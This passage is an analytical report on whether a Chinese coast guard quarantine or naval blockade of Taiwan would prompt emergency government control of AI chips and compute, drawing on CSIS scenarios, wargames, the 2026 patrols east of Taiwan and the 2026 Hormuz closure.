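# Would a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan short of war bring emergency government control of AI?

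## What a quarantine, a blockade and emergency control of AI mean

Taiwan is a self-governing island about 130 km off the coast of China at the nearest point, and the People's Republic of China claims it as its territory. Factories on the island make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An invasion is the best-known danger to that supply, but China could also interrupt the island's trade without invading, by using coast guard ships, inspection rules or a naval cordon.

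If the chips then stopped arriving, governments elsewhere would have to decide what to do about the companies that need them. They could stay with their existing tools, such as subsidies, tariffs and loans for new factories. Or they could go much further and order chipmakers to serve certain customers first, or tell AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) how to use the computers they have. Which is more likely depends a good deal on the kind of interruption, and writers on the subject do not agree on what to call each kind.

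### Quarantine, blockade and gray zone

*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic in a given area. A blockade is primarily military. In a quarantine, the China Coast Guard and a civilian maritime agency would inspect ships bound for Taiwan, with the navy in a supporting role. Food and medicine could still get through. China's aim would be to make shipping companies obey its rules, which would show that it controls access to the island. CSIS places a quarantine in the gray zone, meaning coercion below the threshold of armed conflict. The operation would be only loosely civilian, though, because the China Coast Guard reports to the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military authority.

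"Blockade" has an older meaning in the law of war. Heintschel von Heinegg's *Blockade*, an encyclopedia entry on international law, defines it as "a belligerent operation to prevent vessels and/or aircraft of all nations" from entering or leaving an enemy's ports, airports or coast. Greenwood's *Blockade as Act of War* explains that under the traditional rules, the blockading state could capture any merchant ship that tried to get through, including neutral ships, and a prize court would then award it the ship and cargo. A state that uses these powers is waging war. Taiwan said in October 2024 that it would regard a blockade as an act of war, and 19FortyFive, a defense news site, considers a quarantine the likelier opening move for that reason.

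Beijing has its own reason to avoid the word "blockade". In the RAND study *Implications of a Coercive Quarantine of Taiwan*, Martin, Gunness and colleagues (2022) point out that the legal definition of a blockade presupposes an enemy nation, and China does not accept that Taiwan is a nation. INDSR, a Taiwanese defense institute, adds that declaring a blockade could amount to acknowledging Taiwan as a state, and that a blockading power should publish the blockade's start date, duration, location and extent. A customs inspection carries no such duty. Washington used "quarantine" as a euphemism for its naval cordon in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and since then the term has implied that no state of war exists.

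China has already written the domestic rules it would cite. The Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot* lists the Coast Guard Law, a revised Maritime Traffic Safety Law and a 2024 coast guard order, which together authorize Chinese agencies to board, inspect and detain foreign ships in waters China claims. If Taipei responds with its own coast guard, it accepts the premise that the dispute is a domestic policing matter, but if it sends warships to escort tankers, Beijing can accuse it of militarizing a customs check.

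The name given to an operation doesn't always match what China does. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, by Lin, Hart and colleagues, outlines three blockades. In two of them, China announces "special law enforcement operations" while its navy surrounds the island, and in one of those two, submarines have already mined the ports. A 2025 scenario in Small Wars Journal uses the word "blockade" for ship seizures carried out only by the coast guard and a militia of fishing boats. It is clearer to define the terms by conduct. A quarantine is control of ships bound for Taiwan by China's coast guard and other civilian agencies, presented as law enforcement. A blockade is a military operation to stop traffic in and out, whatever Beijing calls it.

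Some analysts doubt that a quarantine or a blockade could stay short of war. War on the Rocks' *A Chinese Economic Blockade of Taiwan Would Fail or Launch a War* argues that an economic blockade would almost inevitably end in war or in a humiliating Chinese defeat. Martin and colleagues warn that even a quarantine would probably escalate to force quickly. CSIS, however, thinks a quarantine is more feasible than a blockade or an invasion, and more likely in the near term. Part of the disagreement is about scale, since a blockade meant to force surrender would put far more pressure on Taiwan than a week of inspections. The risk of escalation matters here because governments at war have often taken command of industry. It is less clear what they would do before a war, or without one.

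A cutoff means a large fall in the number of chips leaving Taiwan, whatever the cause, and is distinct from both a quarantine and a blockade. The inspection rules in the CSIS scenarios apply to incoming cargo, while chips are exported, mostly by air. A quarantine would affect those exports indirectly, for instance by delaying fuel for Taiwan's power stations, and a mild one might not affect them at all.

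### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD first design an AI chip's circuits in software, and other companies then manufacture the chip. Companies with headquarters in the United States had 65% of the design of logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, in 2022, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study from the American chip industry's trade association and Boston Consulting Group. AI developers have begun to design chips too. OpenAI developed its first, Jalapeño, with the American company Broadcom.

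The next step is fabrication, in which a factory builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for Nvidia, for OpenAI's Jalapeño and for most of their rivals. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $40.2 billion, roughly twelve times that of second-placed Samsung, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. 蘇 also reports that AI processors are keeping TSMC's 5/4-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines full. The nanometer figures name generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones. While those lines are full, TSMC has little room to make up lost output later.

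The processor needs fast memory beside it, and Taiwan is a minor producer of that memory. Samsung of South Korea led the market for DRAM, the main type of working memory, with 38% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM市場3Q26營收年增369% 三星市佔38%居冠* (2026). Memory made up only 3% of Taiwan's chip output in 2025, according to Haver Analytics. Taiwan depends on South Korea for memory.

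Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one finished part. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Most of the world's capacity for this step is in Taiwan, and TSMC is building one of the world's largest packaging sites there, in Chiayi county, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. In April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) described a chronic shortage of advanced packaging capacity, with excess orders going to SPIL, another Taiwanese firm, and to the American companies Amkor and Intel. In June 2025, DIGITIMES had thought a shortage unlikely in 2026.

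The main weakness of American factories as a safeguard is packaging. TSMC's plant in Phoenix has made AI processors for Nvidia, but chips from American plants often still need advanced packaging in Taiwan, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*. TSMC plans to complete two packaging plants in Arizona by 2028, according to the trade publication t.media. Until such plants run at volume, a cutoff could strand wafers from Arizona and memory from South Korea along with Taiwan's own output.

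Last, manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, and Taiwanese companies are prominent here as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese supply partners behind Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. It also says AMD's competing Helios system relies on firms including Taiwan's Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec.

A server already running in a data center in Texas or Finland does not depend on the strait. A cutoff would slow or stop growth in computing power, but it would not remove the installed compute, meaning the AI chips already in use. If a government wanted more computing power for its own purposes during a cutoff, private companies would therefore hold most of what was available.

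### What the percentages count

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production vary, partly because they measure different things. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2025 that Taiwan makes 99% of high-performance chips; Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary calls Taiwan 'world's biggest single point of failure'* objected that he had forgotten Intel. In January 2026 Bessent put the share at 97%, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The New York Times reporter Tripp Mickle called that a slight overstatement of industry estimates and used 90% (Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*). The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, also gives a figure of more than 90%, but for TSMC alone rather than all of Taiwan. Market researchers use other measures. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026)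 has the newest figure, while Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, uses a broader market.

| Share | Date | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2026 | "High-end" chips made in Taiwan | Mickle |
| 72.5% | April–June 2026 | TSMC's part of world foundry revenue, for all kinds of chips and all its plants | Focus Taiwan |
| 44% | 2026 forecast | TSMC's part of a market that also includes firms making chips of their own design | Zeng |
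| 69% | 2022 | Taiwan's part of production of logic chips below 10 nanometers | Tom's Hardware |
| 18% | 2022 | Taiwan's part of factory capacity for all chips, by location of the plant | Varadarajan and colleagues |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of "advanced". If it means below 10 nanometers, South Korea made the remaining 31% in 2022 and Intel made none, because its best process at the time still counted as 10-nanometer. The Hoover Institution put chips that fine at under 5% of world manufacturing capacity in 2019, so Taiwan can have nine-tenths of the high end and less than a fifth of the total.

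The difference between TSMC's market share and Taiwan's matters more for a blockade. TrendForce forecast in 2023 that Taiwan's share of foundry production at 7 nanometers and below would drop from 80% to 66% by 2026, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025 and is higher this year. This is consistent with the forecast, because wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona add to its revenue but lower Taiwan's share of production.

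A cutoff would remove the supply of finished AI chips that pass through Taiwan at any step of production, and none of these figures measures that share directly. The 90% figure is probably the closest, because AI processors are made on the newest production lines, though actual dependence could be higher once packaging is included.

### A scale of government control

"Government control of AI" can mean anything from officials voicing concern at a press conference to a seizure. A five-step scale makes it possible to compare cases as different as an oil embargo and one involving a Dutch chip company.

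1. Statements and monitoring. Officials issue warnings, brief executives and keep track of supplies. American officials gave chip executives classified briefings on Taiwan in 2021 and 2023, and those belong here.
2. Industrial policy. The government uses subsidies, tariffs, loans, purchases or ownership stakes to change what industry builds.
3. Voluntary coordination and compulsory reporting. Companies agree with the government on how to handle a shortage, or have to hand over data on their stocks and orders. They still choose their own customers.
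4. Priority orders and allocation. A priority order is one the government has rated, so that a company must fill it before its other orders. Allocation is a government decision on who receives a scarce good and how much. In the United States the Defense Production Act of 1950 provides for both.
5. Directed operation or public ownership. The government tells a company how to run, or takes it over.

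Emergency direction means steps 4 and 5 of the scale, where a government issues binding orders on what companies make, whom they supply or how they operate. A case's place on the scale is the highest step a government actually took, so legal powers it never used do not count.

Some measures fall near the borders between steps. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told chip executives that the administration wanted them to buy half their chips from American plants or face a 100% tariff. This is heavy pressure, but it stays at step 2 because a company can refuse and pay the tariff. The 10% stake in Intel that Washington acquired in 2025 is also at step 2, because a minority stake does not by itself give the government control of the company. Compulsory reporting is binding, but it only requires a firm to provide information and leaves the firm in charge of its production plans.

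How much an order controls AI also depends on who receives it. If Washington told a chipmaker to supply the Pentagon first, that would be step 4 for chips, but AI developers would only have to wait longer for theirs. An order telling an AI developer which models to train, or whose work to run on its installed compute, would be control of AI in a much stronger sense.

### Duration and ambiguity

How far a government goes toward emergency control of AI probably depends partly on how long the supply crisis lasts. In the smaller of the two CSIS quarantines, China begins to draw down after about a week. In the all-out blockade that Lin and colleagues describe, Beijing is ready to continue for months. These durations matter relative to how long companies' stocks last and how long it takes to replace a supplier. A new factory can take five years or more. A confidential 2022 study for the American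 chip industry found that many of the biggest US technology companies could operate for several months without Taiwan's chips, according to the Times investigation. That estimate predates the present shortage, so stocks of AI chips in particular may run out sooner now.

The stocks run out long before the new plants open. In between, subsidies cannot produce any chips, and dividing up the existing ones is among the few things a government can do. A one-week quarantine ends before the stocks run out. But the shortage can outlast the operation if shipping companies and insurers stay away after the patrol boats leave.

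The other variable is ambiguity about what is happening, who is responsible and whether it will last. A quarantine makes all three unclear. China could tighten its measures gradually, as the Jamestown Foundation observes of Beijing's legal position, so that no single day looks like the start of a crisis. It is harder to tell who is responsible when trade stops because insurers raise their premiums and captains divert without any order from Beijing. The duration is uncertain because Beijing can announce at any moment that it has met its objectives, and CSIS counts it among the advantages for China that a quarantine is easier to reverse than a blockade.

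Uncertainty about how long a quarantine will last gives officials a reason to wait, since most emergency orders are hard to justify when the emergency might end within days. But it could also strengthen the case for government allocation, because companies that can't tell how long a shortage will last tend to hoard and to order twice what they need, which makes the shortage worse. Officials will have to act on the duration they expect, and in the first weeks of a quarantine that estimate may be little better than a guess.

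## How a coast guard quarantine would work, and the patrols of 2026

No public Chinese military text explains how China would run a quarantine of Taiwan. In June 2024 CSIS published two scenarios based on China's past operations, tabletop exercises, private consultations and surveys of experts. One is a limited quarantine aimed mainly at a single port, and the other is a quarantine of the whole island. The scenarios are a useful standard for judging the patrols that China began east of Taiwan in 2026.

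### The limited quarantine and the full one

Both scenarios open with China announcing "enhanced customs inspection rules", which require every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan to file a declaration with Chinese authorities in advance. Enforcement begins 48 hours later. The delay lets China move its ships into position. It also gives captains already at sea some time to comply, which makes the rule look more like ordinary regulation. In the days or weeks before the announcement, China has readied its coast guard and the Maritime Safety Administration, a civilian agency that polices shipping, and has called up fishing boats from its maritime militia.

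In the limited version, China does not say where it will inspect ships, but it intends to target Kaohsiung, in Taiwan's southwest. An estimated 57% of Taiwan's maritime trade came in through that port in 2022, and the island's largest liquefied natural gas terminal is nearby. More than ten patrol ships wait off Kaohsiung, with smaller groups off Taichung and Taipei. About 20 militia boats keep watch but do not board ships. Nearly 30 warships stay farther out to deter foreign navies and respond if Taiwan's navy tries to escort merchant ships in.

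Chinese officers may board and inspect a ship that ignores the rule and question its crew, and its owner risks fines and the loss of access to the Chinese market. Over the week, though, they stop and search only one or two vessels, all Taiwanese-owned. Chinese-flagged ships and most foreign lines comply, mainly because shipping companies want to protect their business in China. CSIS would count compliance by around 75% of companies as a considerable success for Beijing.

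The full quarantine enforces the same rule with far more force. China declares a zone extending 24 nautical miles (44 km) around the entire island, the same limit as the contiguous zone in which Taiwan claims policing powers. More than three dozen law-enforcement ships, about a quarter of the two Chinese agencies' oceangoing fleet, patrol the zone and cover the northern and eastern ports as well as the western ones. The navy adds an aircraft carrier. Officers stop at least one or two ships a day. They seize several that have not complied and impound them at ports in China.

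Ships with approved paperwork still get through the full quarantine. But many companies can't predict how China will enforce its rules, so they delay shipments, and trade into Taiwan falls noticeably. It falls by more than the seizures alone would cause, and Beijing doesn't fully control the drop.

China can scale down easily in both versions, because a law-enforcement operation can end without an enemy conceding anything. Beijing can declare success whenever it chooses. It starts sending ships home after about a week in the limited quarantine and after more than two weeks in the full one. It can also adjust the number of ships depending on how many companies obey and what the American military does. Some ships stay, so China has more vessels around Taiwan than before. CSIS calls this a "new normal" and thinks it would make a larger operation easier later.

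CSIS judges that neither quarantine could force Taiwan to surrender. Both would be far more complex than anything China had carried out by 2024.

### Would the United States intervene?

CSIS also asked American and Taiwanese experts whether the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine of Taiwan. Only 13% of the Americans and 9% of the Taiwanese were "completely confident" that it would, but an expert who thought intervention fairly likely would not have given that answer. The experts were more skeptical about intervention in a quarantine than in a blockade or an invasion. Even fewer of them were confident that allies would support an American-led operation.

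The doubt has practical grounds. CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard*, also from 2024, points out that China could leave American and Japanese ships alone and keep the Taiwan Strait open to through traffic. Other governments would then have to decide whether any response was warranted. The US Coast Guard had only four ships based in Guam, its nearest port to Taiwan, and Japan's coast guard had no legal authority to escort foreign ships to Taiwanese ports. That leaves the US Navy, but sending warships against coast guard cutters would make Washington look like the side that escalated.

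A president who decided not to send ships could still issue emergency orders at home. An order to an American chipmaker needs no allied support and carries no risk of a collision at sea, so a president might find it easier than sending ships. But a government that can't decide whether a customs inspection is a crisis will also find it hard to tell its own companies that there is an emergency.

CSIS considers a quarantine more likely than a blockade or an invasion but gives no percentage. In a 2023 survey that Lin and colleagues cite, experts thought a violent blockade slightly more likely than an invasion over the next five years. Neither ranking gives the chance of a quarantine in any particular year.

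### The blockade wargames

A second CSIS project, described in *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), used 26 wargames set in 2028 to examine what happens if Taiwan resists. In all of them China declares an exclusion zone and orders ships entering it to stop first at a Chinese port for inspection. Any ship that refuses faces search, seizure and attack. *Lights Out?* calls any such effort a blockade, but at the mildest level only the coast guard, the Maritime Safety Administration and the militia take part, and they do not open fire. Judged by conduct, that level is a quarantine, although it is harsher than those in the 2024 scenarios, where a ship needs only approved paperwork.

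China had four levels of escalation to choose from:

1. Nonmilitary forces board and seize merchant ships.
2. Submarines and mines attack shipping in international waters.
3. Chinese forces openly attack merchant ships and their escorts at sea.
4. China strikes Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan.

Taiwan and the United States also had four levels of escalation. At the first, Taiwan kept its military close to its own coast. At the second, Taiwan's military could attack Chinese forces that tried to board merchant ships. At the third, the United States joined the fighting inside the zone, and at the fourth, it could also strike targets outside the zone, including the Chinese mainland. In 21 games, the researchers fixed a combination of levels and kept the players to it. In the other five, the players could escalate as they liked. The games covered 20 weeks of simulated time, according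 to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). For each week, the researchers estimated how much cargo arrived and how that affected Taiwan's economy.

In simulated blockades, Taiwan's military could defeat China's coast guard and militia without help. It could not cope with submarines and mines, which destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan even when the United States supplied munitions. When American forces intervened, convoys kept the island supplied in most scenarios, often with huge losses. Casualties ran into the thousands even at lower levels of escalation.

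The five free games are relevant to the dispute over whether a quarantine or blockade can stay short of war. Players were reluctant to escalate, but in most games they answered each apparent escalation with a small one of their own. Two games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan, while players in the other three stopped earlier. Five games are too few to estimate the probability of war, and all of them started from the assumption that China had chosen a blockade and that Taiwan would fight it. They do show how a war could begin without either side planning one.

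Energy was Taiwan's weak point. Natural gas ran out after about 10 days in every scenario, coal after seven weeks without new deliveries, and oil after 20 weeks. Defense News reports that electricity production might fall to 20% of its normal level, at which point all manufacturing on the island, including chipmaking, would stop.

Cancian recommends that Taiwan prepare for this with measures that would count as emergency direction. Taipei should ensure it can requisition every Taiwanese-owned ship, whatever its flag, and plan to control imports and distribute them to the activities that need them most. Taiwan's government would therefore probably be the first to allocate anything in a quarantine. If it had to choose which factories kept their electricity, it would in effect decide how many AI chips the rest of the world received, perhaps well before Washington issued any order.

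### How inspections at sea could stop chips

Chips leave Taiwan mostly by plane, so a patrol boat off Kaohsiung would not intercept most of them. China could disrupt the chip supply in several other ways, only some of which follow from inspecting ships.

Closing the airspace is the most direct method. In the blockades that Lin and colleagues describe, China declares an exclusion zone for aircraft as well as ships, and in the milder versions military aircraft patrol around the island to enforce it. This is a military operation, which makes it a blockade. A milder method would be to make airlines declare their flights or cargo to Chinese authorities, as the customs rule does for ships. As a partial precedent, many airlines, including American ones, complied with China's demands when it declared an air defense identification zone over much of the East China Sea in 2013. CSIS notes that a quarantine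 could extend to air traffic, but both scenarios it works through in detail are maritime. An air declaration rule might not delay any chips at first, but it would give Beijing a list of shipments and a procedure for refusing them.

A Chinese export permit would go further. Beijing would announce that certain goods may not leave Taiwan without its license, and it could apply the rule to advanced chips while leaving food and fuel alone. Neither CSIS scenario includes such a rule, and Chinese officers would have no way to check cargo at a Taiwanese airport. Like the limited quarantine, the permit would have to rely on airlines, freight companies and chip buyers fearing what they could lose in China. Of the measures considered here, it would probably do the most to provoke emergency orders in Washington, because its target would be obvious and American companies would have to choose openly between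 obeying Beijing and going without the chips.

The remaining routes start with ships. One is insurance, which could become expensive or unavailable after the first seizures. Cancian advises the United States and Taiwan to plan guarantees, subsidies or reinsurance to keep ships and aircraft moving. Inspections at sea would probably affect the cost of insuring ships first, and air cargo would be less exposed unless China also threatened flights.

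Fuel is the most serious indirect route, because Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. Chip factories also use imported chemicals and gases, and any that arrive by sea would fall under the declaration rule too. A factory with some of these in stock could handle a short delay better than a long one. Planes can carry chips out, but in the wargames an airlift could bring in only a small percentage of Taiwan's normal daily deliveries, and power stations need large amounts of fuel.

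A ship inspection regime alone would therefore affect shipping insurance, fuel and chemicals. It would not close the airspace or create an export permit requirement. Whether it led to a cutoff would depend on how shipping companies responded, and the two CSIS projects make different assumptions about that. In the 2024 scenarios, most companies file the paperwork and the cargo arrives, though with delays in the full version. In the wargames, regular shipping companies refuse the risk once a blockade begins, and governments have to find other ships. Part of the difference comes from the rules, since filing a form is a much smaller burden than diverting to a Chinese port.

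Taipei could also turn a paperwork rule into a real shortage if it forbade ships to file declarations with China, to defend its claim to jurisdiction. A limited one-week quarantine would probably not measurably reduce chip exports, but a two-week quarantine with seizures could if gas tankers stayed away for most of that time.

### The patrols east of Taiwan

In May 2026 Japan and the Philippines said they would begin formal talks on their maritime boundary. Beijing objected that the talks involved Chinese waters off Taiwan. Late on June 6 Chinese state media reported that China had responded with a "special maritime traffic law-enforcement operation" east of the island (Blanchard, 2026, *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*).

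The next afternoon, three Chinese coast guard ships and another government vessel entered restricted waters about 30 nautical miles southwest of Taiwan's southern tip. Taiwan sent seven coast guard vessels and said it had "expelled" all four ships by late afternoon. Taipei released a recording of the radio exchange, which MarineLink's *Taiwan "Expels" Chinese Ships from Restricted Waters* (2026) quotes. In it, a Chinese officer calls the area "waters under Chinese jurisdiction" and tells the Taiwanese not to interfere with official duties. The Taiwanese officer answers that China has no sovereign rights east of Taiwan. *Taiwan underscores maritime rights* (Chen, Yao and Khan, 2026) reports that the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles Taiwan's policy toward China, said the same day that no country may violate Taiwan's rights over its territorial waters and economic zone.

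Over the following two days, Chinese ships radioed three passing merchant ships to ask for details such as their ports of departure and destination. Taiwan's coast guard broadcast messages telling the Chinese crews to stop harassing ships and the merchant captains to ignore the questions. It said that traffic continued normally and that the Chinese vessels did not board, inspect or approach any ships. Blanchard quotes Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, accusing China of fabricating "a facade" of jurisdiction.

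Foreign governments protested that month. A US State Department spokesperson urged Beijing to end its military, diplomatic and economic pressure on Taiwan. On June 24 the British, French and German offices in Taipei issued a joint statement, which AP's *UK, Germany and France express concern over Chinese actions east of Taiwan* (2026) describes as rare, saying that "novel Chinese activity" endangered regional stability. *US, UK, France, Germany raise alarm about Chinese patrols off eastern Taiwan* (Lee, Blanchard and Martina, 2026) reports that the United States also voiced alarm and that freedom of navigation was among the concerns. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the four countries should respect its sovereignty and stop "confusing right and wrong", according to Global Times' *FM urges relevant countries to respect China's sovereignty, stop twisting facts* (2026).

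On July 1, Hsieh Ching-chin, deputy head of Taiwan's coast guard, told lawmakers that Taiwanese ships should report any incident and not respond if the Chinese went beyond questions and demanded to board for an inspection. In an urgent case, Taiwanese coast guard vessels would sail between the two ships. They would also intervene if China made the same demand of a foreign ship in Taiwan's waters, Hsieh said, according to Reuters' *Taiwan ships should ignore boarding requests by China coast guard, Taipei says* (2026).

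Three days later China sent a new coast guard fleet to replace the June task force, according to Jackson and Blanchard's *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback* (2026). By the end of July Beijing had changed its explanation. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026) described the July 31 patrol as "routine", no longer "special", and gave its purpose as keeping navigation orderly and protecting the lives and property of Chinese people, including Taiwanese. Beijing no longer cited the Japanese and Philippine talks. Taipei called the patrol "fake law enforcement, real expansion of power", according to Reuters' *China Coast Guard Patrols Waters East of Taiwan, Angering Taipei* (2026). That same week the de facto American embassy released a photograph of the US Coast Guard cutter Midgett in formation with a Taiwanese coast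 guard ship, a rare public sign that the two services work together.

Announcements have followed about once a month. Four more came between September and the end of November. Coverage includes Taipei Times' *Coast guard deploys patrols to 'monitor' China ships in east* (2026) and Reuters' *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026) and *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026). Most of the positions are given relative to Green Island and Orchid Island, which lie 30 to 50 km off Taiwan's southeast coast.

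| Announced | Chinese ships | Location or activity | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 6 | Coast guard and maritime safety ships | Radio questions to three merchant ships | Blanchard |
| July 4 | New coast guard fleet | Replaced the June task force | Jackson and Blanchard |
| July 31 | Xiushan and Chongming | 151 nautical miles east and 43 northeast of Orchid Island | Reuters |
| September 3 | Two ships | 105 and 74 nautical miles east of Green Island | Taipei Times |
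| September 29 | Group led by Zhujiajian | Waters east of Taiwan | Xinhua |
| October 31 | Two ships | Radio message about law enforcement, with an offer of help | Reuters |
| November 30 | Two ships | 186 nautical miles east of Green Island and 53 east of Orchid Island | Reuters |

The seven entries probably describe one continuing presence with changes of crew. The September 3 announcement said that a group led by the ship Putuoshan had been strengthening control of the area since August, Xinhua reported, and the November 30 announcement used similar words to date the latest group's work to the start of November. Xinhua added that coast guard groups had "maintained routine patrols" there over recent months. A foreign ministry that protests only after each announcement is therefore responding more to the publicity than to the ships' presence.

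China also sent more government ships to the waters around Taiwan as a whole. The Taipei Times reported a record 244 in July, up from 55 in June and 58 in July 2025. Another 152 were counted in the first 21 days of August. About 60% were coast guard ships, and the rest were research vessels and other government boats. These are monthly totals, not the number of ships there at one time. In August a Chinese ministry surveyed the seabed east of Taiwan to help create what state television called "one map" for planning and managing resources.

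Taiwanese officials believe China is practicing for a blockade. Reuters notes that they regard the waters off the east coast as critical for supplies from allies in wartime. The November patrol came two days after local elections in which Taiwan's ruling party doubled the number of cities and counties it controls.

### Boardings, chips and the response so far

Neither Taiwan nor China reported any request to board a ship during the June operation, and Reuters' coverage of the later patrols mentions no boarding either. The closest known case was in 2024, when Chinese coast guard officers briefly boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat near Kinmen, a Taiwan-controlled island group next to the Chinese coast, and checked its papers.

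It is unclear whether the patrols affected chip exports. They had no obvious way to do so, because the ships did not stop cargo and stayed well out to sea. TSMC could not keep pace with the AI boom despite a fivefold expansion, according to a Taipei Times headline in early September, which suggests a shortage of capacity rather than delivery problems. The headline doesn't rule out a small effect, such as higher insurance costs or a delayed shipment of chemicals.

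Governments are known to have responded to the patrols with protests, monitoring and some visible cooperation between coast guards. These responses are at step 1 on the scale of government control. The protests concerned navigation, coercion and regional stability. It is unknown whether any government also changed a chip or AI policy because of the patrols. A connection would be hard to prove, since Washington had other reasons to act on chips and AI in 2026.

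### How the patrols compare with the scenarios

The patrols resemble the opening of the quarantine CSIS describes in several ways. China presents them as law enforcement, its coast guard leads them, and the Maritime Safety Administration joined in June. The radio questions about origin and destination resemble a spoken version of the customs declaration. The coast guard has also rehearsed the next step, practicing how to surround and board a fishing vessel, apparently a Chinese one, east of Taiwan near Hualien during military exercises in May 2024, according to CSIS.

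The patrols differ from a quarantine more than they resemble one. China has announced no customs rule, starting date or penalties, so a captain who ignores a radio call loses nothing. The announced patrols since late July have involved about two ships each, while the limited quarantine would put more than ten off Kaohsiung alone. From July to November, Taiwan reported the ships between 43 and 186 nautical miles from its outlying islands, well beyond the 24-mile zone. The patrols are also better placed to watch the approach from the Pacific than to inspect most of Taiwan's trade, because the island's busiest ports face west.

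CSIS expected a burst of enforcement lasting a week or two, followed by a larger permanent presence. Since June, Beijing has already built up that presence without the enforcement. It has kept ships east of Taiwan for about six months at little cost, and no single event has called for more than a statement from foreign governments. If Beijing later decides to inspect cargo, some of its ships will already be there, and their presence will be routine.

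Taiwan would find the larger operation much harder to contest. On June 7 it sent seven vessels against four Chinese ones. It could not keep up that ratio against the three dozen ships of a full quarantine, because in 2024 it had only ten oceangoing coast guard ships, according to CSIS, while China had more than 150.

A move from patrols to a quarantine might still be fairly easy to recognize. Beijing would have to publish its customs rule for shipping companies to obey it, and the 48 hours before enforcement would give other governments a short warning. A single boarding east of Taiwan would be more ambiguous. Beijing could call it a safety check, and Taipei has already said that it would put a coast guard ship in between. Officials in Washington might then have to deal with a collision before they knew whether a quarantine had begun.

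## The Hormuz closure of 2026 and Taiwan's chip factories

A war in the Persian Gulf interrupted supplies that Taiwan's chip factories need, whereas the patrols east of the island have not stopped any cargo. On February 28, 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and on March 4 Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled to a liquid for shipping) normally passed through the strait. Taiwan was not a party to the war, and nobody was targeting its trade. The closure is therefore a test of how Taiwan's chip industry copes when fuel and materials stop arriving for reasons unrelated to China.

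### What stopped, and for how long

Iran also attacked Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest LNG export hub. The damage reduced Qatar's LNG export capacity by about 17%, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a memo for the French research institute Ifri. The state company QatarEnergy said repairs could take three to five years, and it released itself from some long-term contracts for up to five years. The remaining capacity was of little use to buyers in Asia while tankers could not leave the Gulf safely. Qatar also exports helium, a byproduct of its gas fields, mostly through the strait.

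The strait never reopened permanently. Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in April, but the US Navy then blockaded Iranian ports until late May. MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026) reported that Iran lifted its own effective blockade in June, then declared the strait shut again within days. The ceasefire collapsed in July after Iran struck several merchant ships. In August, tracking data showed no Qatar-linked LNG tankers passing through, though some may have switched off their transponders, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026).

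Traffic has since partly recovered. Offshore Engineer's *LNG Flows Through Hormuz Hit Seven-Month High* (2026) counted 21 LNG cargoes leaving the strait in September. In October 31 left, 23 of them from Qatar, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hormuz LNG Traffic Hits Highest in October since Iran War Began* (2026). In early December gas in Asia and Europe still cost more than twice its prewar price, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026). The disruption has now lasted nine months, far longer than either quarantine in the CSIS scenarios.

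### Taiwan's exposure

Published figures for Taiwan's dependence on the Gulf range from 16% to 86%, mostly because they count different things. Qatar supplied 34% of Taiwan's LNG imports in 2025. Gas generated about 48% of the island's electricity that year, so Qatari gas accounted for roughly 16% of electricity, as Simorre calculates. Nearly 70% of Taiwan's crude oil came from the Middle East in 2024, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, but Taiwan burns very little oil to make electricity. The highest figure, 86%, is Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium imports.

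Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy, and gas was the main worry because the island stores little of it. In February 2026, just before the closure, it had 11 days of gas and about five months of oil, according to government data in SETN's *封鎖啟示錄*. CSIS puts the reserves at 12 days of gas and about 40 days of coal. TSMC uses 9% of the island's electricity, and CSIS expects that to reach 15% around 2030.

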